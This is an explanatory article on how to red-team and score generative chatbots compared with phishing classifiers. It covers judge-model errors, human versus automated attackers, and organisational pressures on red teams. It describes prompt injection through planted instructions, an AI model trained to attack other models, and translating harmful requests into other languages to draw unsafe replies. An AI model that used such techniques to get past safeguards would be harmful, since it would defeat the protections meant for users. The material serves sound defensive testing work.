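Some tests of generative models also have a clear pass or fail result. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. One of the attacker's goals was to make the agent sell an expensive item for $0.50, and anyone can check the price. Other tests in the project checked whether a model had revealed a PIN.

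The difficulty of scoring a red-team test depends mostly on whether a failure is a matter of fact or of judgement, which the company can partly control. Testing the rule "The chatbot must not give bad advice" requires a judge, while a short program, or at worst a quick look, is enough for "The chatbot must not promise a refund of more than $50". *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers also move towards objectives that are easier to measure. It suggests testing each type of harm separately instead of combining copyright, fairness and toxicity in one score. Some developers never tried to stop their models from reproducing copyrighted text, so a bad copyright score may reflect a design choice rather than a weak defence.

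A company can only write rules for its chatbot about failures it has thought of. Rando and colleagues acknowledge a related objection, that researchers gave up simplified problems because they wanted to work on real security. The company can measure how often the chatbot breaks the existing rules and separately look for failures that no rule covers.

### Why a chatbot's input has no natural limit

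The main reason for the difference is that a classifier's right answer depends on the input, so an attack fails if it turns a phishing email into a harmless one. Some outputs of a chatbot, by contrast, are wrong whatever the user typed:

the filter fails if: it labels the altered email legitimate, and the email is still phishing

the chatbot fails if: its reply is forbidden

A tester red-teaming a chatbot has no original message to stay close to and can type anything, at any length, over as many turns as the chatbot allows.

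Researchers who work on image classifiers usually limit how much an attack can change an image, for example to 8 of the 255 brightness levels in each pixel, so that its true label stays the same. Replacing a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog therefore doesn't count as an attack. Rando and colleagues describe resisting attacks within such a limit as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since a classifier that passes may still fail on larger changes. The limit does give researchers a common test, and Rando and colleagues see no equivalent for chatbots.

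Some researchers think a chatbot's task is easier than a classifier's, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs and doesn't need to determine when they would be right. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous information can take many forms, so it is hard even to define which outputs the chatbot must never produce.

But many of a company's own rules do depend on the input. The chatbot may tell customers their own address but nobody else's, and "we have refunded you" is a fine reply if it is true. Testers also need a rule for which inputs count. Rando and colleagues note that if a user types an insult and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the insult in the reply reveals no new weakness.

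The contrast is also weaker on the classifier's side. A phisher can write a message from scratch and ignore the word limits used in laboratory attacks, so in practice a phishing filter's input is almost as open as a chatbot's.

Real attackers are limited by their access. Wallace and colleagues let their attacking program change only one item that an agent reads, such as a single search result, or a few unimportant files. Automatic checks rejected any attack that broke these rules. Similarly, the threat model for the phishing filter lets the sender write anything but gives them no scores and only 20 tries. Limiting access suits both systems better than limiting the number of changed words.

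Having no limit on the input also removes a useful check on the test. Schwinn and colleagues explain that an attacker who can change an image without restriction should always be able to fool a classifier, so a failed attack means something is wrong with the test. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without restrictions, so the tester can't tell from a failure whether the model is robust or the attack is weak.

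### Do people still find better attacks than programs?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes early research on image classifiers as unusual within computer security. In most of the field, people find the best attacks and use programs to help. With image classifiers, simple algorithms that needed little computation did far better than any person, because a program can calculate which tiny change to each pixel increases the error most.

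Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so an attack on text has to search through combinations of words. An attack on a generative model also needs a stand-in for a goal as vague as "write something harmful". According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string about as long as a short sentence. An attack on a text classifier also has to search through words, but its goal is clear and the attacker can sometimes see a score, which is why TextFooler needs only a few hundred queries.

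Rando and colleagues, citing research from 2024, state that manual attacks are still better than automated ones at finding the worst cases. Nasr and colleagues found some support for this in 2025, when they attacked 12 published defences and held a contest with over 500 participants. The participants succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none. But automated attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence also had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

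As of late 2026, the claim is no longer true in general. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack other models. They tested it on scenarios from a 2025 contest in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, did about as well as the human contestants when it could submit only one untested attack. GPT-Red, which could test and revise its attacks, did substantially better than the contestants.

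*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a larger comparison of 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The participants who automated their attacks may have been more skilled to begin with, so automation may not explain the whole gap.

Wallace and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show GPT-Red is better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never tries. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues more generally that programs are better than people at searching a fixed list of harms but don't detect when something is missing from the list. Gaikwad compares this to the security of cash machines around 1990, when cryptographers had checked the mathematics carefully but almost all of the fraud came from faulty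 installations and the way bank staff worked.

Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on an open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful requests in English, but it gave 35 unsafe replies (9.3%) to the 375 translations of those requests into five other languages. An English-only test would have missed this weakness, although the exact figures are uncertain because one program translated the requests and another judged the replies. Once a person had decided to include other languages, the experiment was fully automatic, which illustrates well how to divide the work between people and software.

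*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) similarly notes that automation covers more ground but lacks the context needed to recognise real-world harm. People should decide what to look for, and programs should do most of the searching. This division of work also suits the phishing filter. Redwood Research's contractors, for example, fooled a classifier faster with a tool that suggested words.

### Who judges the replies?

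When testers attack the filter, people only have to check that the altered emails still work as phishing. With the chatbot, someone has to judge every reply that a simple rule can't settle. An automated test can produce thousands of replies, so testers usually use a judge model to label each reply harmful or acceptable. The judge model is itself a text classifier, with its own false positives and false negatives.

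Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. A researcher had labelled 48 of the replies harmful. The table shows how four of the judges did.

| Judge | Harmful replies missed, of 48 | Harmless replies flagged, of 992 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

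OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 replies as harmful, fairly close to the 48 that were actually harmful, but only 13 of the flagged replies were harmful. A tester who looked only at the overall rate would have thought the tool accurate. It performed poorly partly because it has no category for misinformation, which many of the attacks tried to elicit. It also flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

The choice of judge changed which model looked safer. By the researcher's labels, attacks succeeded at similar rates, on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% according to the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI Moderation.

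*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a more alarming result. On 6,642 replies to attacks, four judges matched people's labels only slightly better than chance. But a fifth judge had already flagged all of those replies as harmful, and people agreed on only 1,437 (22%). The sample therefore contained few of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. Judges are reliable on most replies, but not on many of those that decide the result. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, which included the easy cases, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but 39 of the 48 harmful replies were among the 112 they disagreed on.

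An attack program that tries thousands of variations and stops at the first reply the judge flags is likely to stop at one of the judge's mistakes. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations seemed the strongest but was the weakest after a correction for false positives. Collecting several flagged replies for each request made the results more reliable. Using several judges helped little, because they often made the same mistakes.

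Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors when the tester makes one attempt per request:

reported rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good replies wrongly flagged

Suppose attacks on the company's chatbot really succeed 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 3% of the good replies. The reported rate is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.7%, which is more than twice the true rate. About three in five of the reported failures are false alarms. If the company has people label a random sample of replies, including some that the judge didn't flag, it can estimate both of the judge's error rates and work backwards:

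true rate = (reported rate − share wrongly flagged) / (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

The company should make these estimates separately for each chatbot it compares. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems actually succeed half of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so one system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%.

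People's labels depend on the instructions they get. For requests about weapons or hacking, Wan and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it gave steps, even ones that wouldn't work, but they counted fake news as harmful only if it was plausible enough to do harm. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged only whether the model had complied, not whether the result would work, so they might have counted the joke about the Tesla as a failure. Neither rule is wrong, but a company has to choose one and write it down before the test.

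### Is the system still useful, and can anyone repeat the test?

An email filter that blocks every message is useless, and so is a chatbot that refuses every request. The filter's failure shows up immediately in its false-positive rate, but Rando and colleagues argue that usefulness is much harder to measure for language models, because people use them for an open-ended range of tasks. Measuring it is easier for a chatbot with one job, such as customer service, because the company can ask it 500 typical customer questions and count the correct answers.

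A chatbot can also look safe because it can't do what the attacker wants. Gaikwad left requests for copyrighted song lyrics out of the results for this reason. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced English lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so it looked safe in Yoruba only because it wrote the language badly.

Tests of the company's own filter are easy to repeat because a saved version always gives the same email the same score. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. If it runs on a provider's model, that model can also change without notice, as can a filter bought from a vendor.

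A generative model's replies can vary randomly, so it is essential to report the number of tries. If a request produces a forbidden reply 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack got 392 tries per request and its rival got one, so its figures didn't establish that the first attack was more effective.

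The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a red team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change what it finds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of instructions in 22,500 simulated attacks, keeping everything else about the attacker the same. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a risk very broadly or very precisely than when they were in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, but less often when they included definitions of it. Programs carried out and judged the attacks, so human testers may respond differently. A company should still keep the instructions with the results, because nobody can repeat the test without them.

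Replaying saved attacks is an equally weak test of generative models and filters. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 contest, but contestants had written them for earlier models. GPT-Red's new attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time, which is stronger evidence of its robustness.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that no amount of red-teaming can guarantee that a language model is safe. They compare language models to ordinary software, where the number of possible paths through a program grows too fast for anyone to test them all. A phishing filter can't be tested exhaustively either, but a proof can cover changes to a small number of words. A chatbot has no agreed set of inputs for a proof to cover.

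### What happens inside organisations

Earlier interviews with data scientists showed that organisations often have nobody assigned to test a classifier against attacks. Organisations are more likely to assign people to red-team a generative model, but those people may have little power. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were closely involved in it. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was finished, when any serious finding would require expensive changes.

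Managers sometimes didn't want the attackers to succeed. One participant said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that his team should let the defenders win. Managers of another team angrily ordered it to stop after it found that it could interfere with an AI weather system at a basic level. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers who were defending. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

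Some of the tests were also very narrow. A participant who tested a government chatbot checked whether it would produce any of the 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive keywords on a list. This method is simple, repeatable and measurable, as Schwinn and colleagues recommend, but it misses any harm that doesn't involve a listed word. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

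Eleven participants had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them, mostly because they found them inaccurate or unsuited to their work. The tools have improved since those interviews, so this may have changed. Red-teaming a generative model can also be distressing, while attacking a phishing filter usually isn't. Testers read or watch a lot of harmful material, and most of their companies offered no psychological support. One participant described managers gradually moving the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women.

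Ren and colleagues recruited many participants through personal contacts. More than half of the participants had under a year's experience, and five were university researchers. The study therefore can't show how common these problems are. The timing problem probably applies to classifiers as well, and setting a pass mark early would help with both kinds of model.

### One company, two exercises

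*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) points out that human red-teaming takes skilled people and a lot of planning. Most of the cost of red-teaming the chatbot is the time people spend attacking it and reading the conversations. In the filter's test, two reviewers each read the 240 delivered emails, which takes eight hours of combined work at a minute per email. Reading 1,500 chatbot conversations at two minutes each would take 50 hours. The company can reduce this by having a judge model read everything and people read only the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest.

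The two exercises also end differently. The filter's test ends when every email has either got through or used up its 20 tries. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods for red-teaming generative models. Some had time limits, ranging from 30 minutes to two weeks, while others ended after a fixed number of queries or when the search stopped making progress. A sensible rule for the chatbot is to set a time limit but extend it if testers are still finding new kinds of failure on the last day.

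A tester should keep examining a failure after it appears. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises current practice for stopping there, which leaves open whether anyone could use the harmful reply. If a company's chatbot promises a refund, the company needs to know whether a customer could collect the money.

The figures in both plans are invented.

| Decision | Phishing filter | Customer chatbot |
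|---|---|---|
| Failure | A phishing email reaches an inbox | The chatbot breaks one of five written rules, or does something else the company wouldn't accept |
| Starting point | 500 recent phishing emails | The five rules, then free exploration |
| Permitted input | Any text, if the email still works as phishing | Anything a customer could type or upload |
| Search | A rewriting agent with 20 tries per email, then people | A program that holds 300 separate conversations per rule, and six people for three days |
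| Staff | Data scientist and security analyst | Developer, security analyst, lawyer, two customer-service staff and someone from outside the project |
| Judge | Delivery records, and reviewers who check that the emails still work | A program for clear rules, a judge model for the rest, and people who check its flags and 200 unflagged conversations |
| Usefulness check | 10,000 legitimate emails | 500 ordinary customer questions |
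| Budget | $40,000, mostly for building the tests and checking emails | $40,000, mostly for attacking and reading |
| Stopping rule | Every email has got through or had 20 tries | Three days, extended if the last day finds new kinds of failure |
| Output | An error rate with an interval, such as 30% (26% to 34%) | A failure rate for each rule, and a catalogue of other failures |
| Release | Attack success rate of at most 4% | No serious failure left unrepaired, and at most 1% for each rule |

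Testers also measure an error rate for the chatbot, but only for its written rules. As with the filter, 300 independent tries without a failure are enough to rule out a rate above 1%. Testers have to vary the conversations for each rule to keep the tries independent.

The catalogue should give the full conversation for each failure, how serious it is, who could exploit it and how often it recurs in 20 repeats. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming as an existence proof, because one confirmed example shows that a failure is possible. If the chatbot reveals a single customer's address, the company has to fix the problem and doesn't need to know first how often it happens. But the company can't use catalogues to rank two chatbots, because one with 40 listed failures may be safer than one with 20 if its testers were better or had more time.

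### When a language model is the classifier

Suppose the company replaces its phishing filter with a language model that labels each email "phishing" or "legitimate". Although the model is generative, the company should test it as a classifier because its task is to choose a label.

The new filter also needs the extra tests for prompted models, such as repeated runs and emails with planted instructions. Its robustness can also depend on the wording of its prompt. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judge models, reports a result in which robustness varied by up to 40% between prompt templates. The company should therefore retest the filter whenever it changes the prompt.

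The judge that scores the chatbot's replies is also a language model used as a classifier. Before relying on it, the company should test it on replies that people have labelled, including some from real attacks, because judges are least reliable on those.

### When a classifier checks the chatbot's replies

The bank in the first section wanted a classifier to stop any chatbot reply that someone could read as financial advice. A system like this needs both methods. To test the classifier alone, testers collect forbidden and acceptable replies, reword the forbidden ones without removing the advice, and count how many of those it misses and how many acceptable ones it stops. If the chatbot writes 10,000 acceptable replies a day and the classifier stops 1% of them, 100 replies a day never reach customers.

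When a classifier screens a chatbot's replies, testers have to attack the whole system as a customer could, by typing to the chatbot. A forbidden reply counts as a failure only if it reaches the customer. Separate tests of the chatbot and the classifier can't reliably show how many forbidden replies will get through. If 1,000 attacks make the chatbot write 50 forbidden replies, and the classifier caught 90% of forbidden replies when tested alone, the company would expect five to get through. But the same attacks may make the chatbot word its replies unusually, and if the classifier catches only 60% of those, 20 will get through.

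The judge in this test has to differ from the classifier that checks the replies. Rando and colleagues warn that a system can get a nearly perfect score if its classifier resembles the judge, because the judge misses the same replies that the classifier lets through. In the bank's case, people who know the rules on financial advice should read a sample of the replies that both the classifier and the judge passed.
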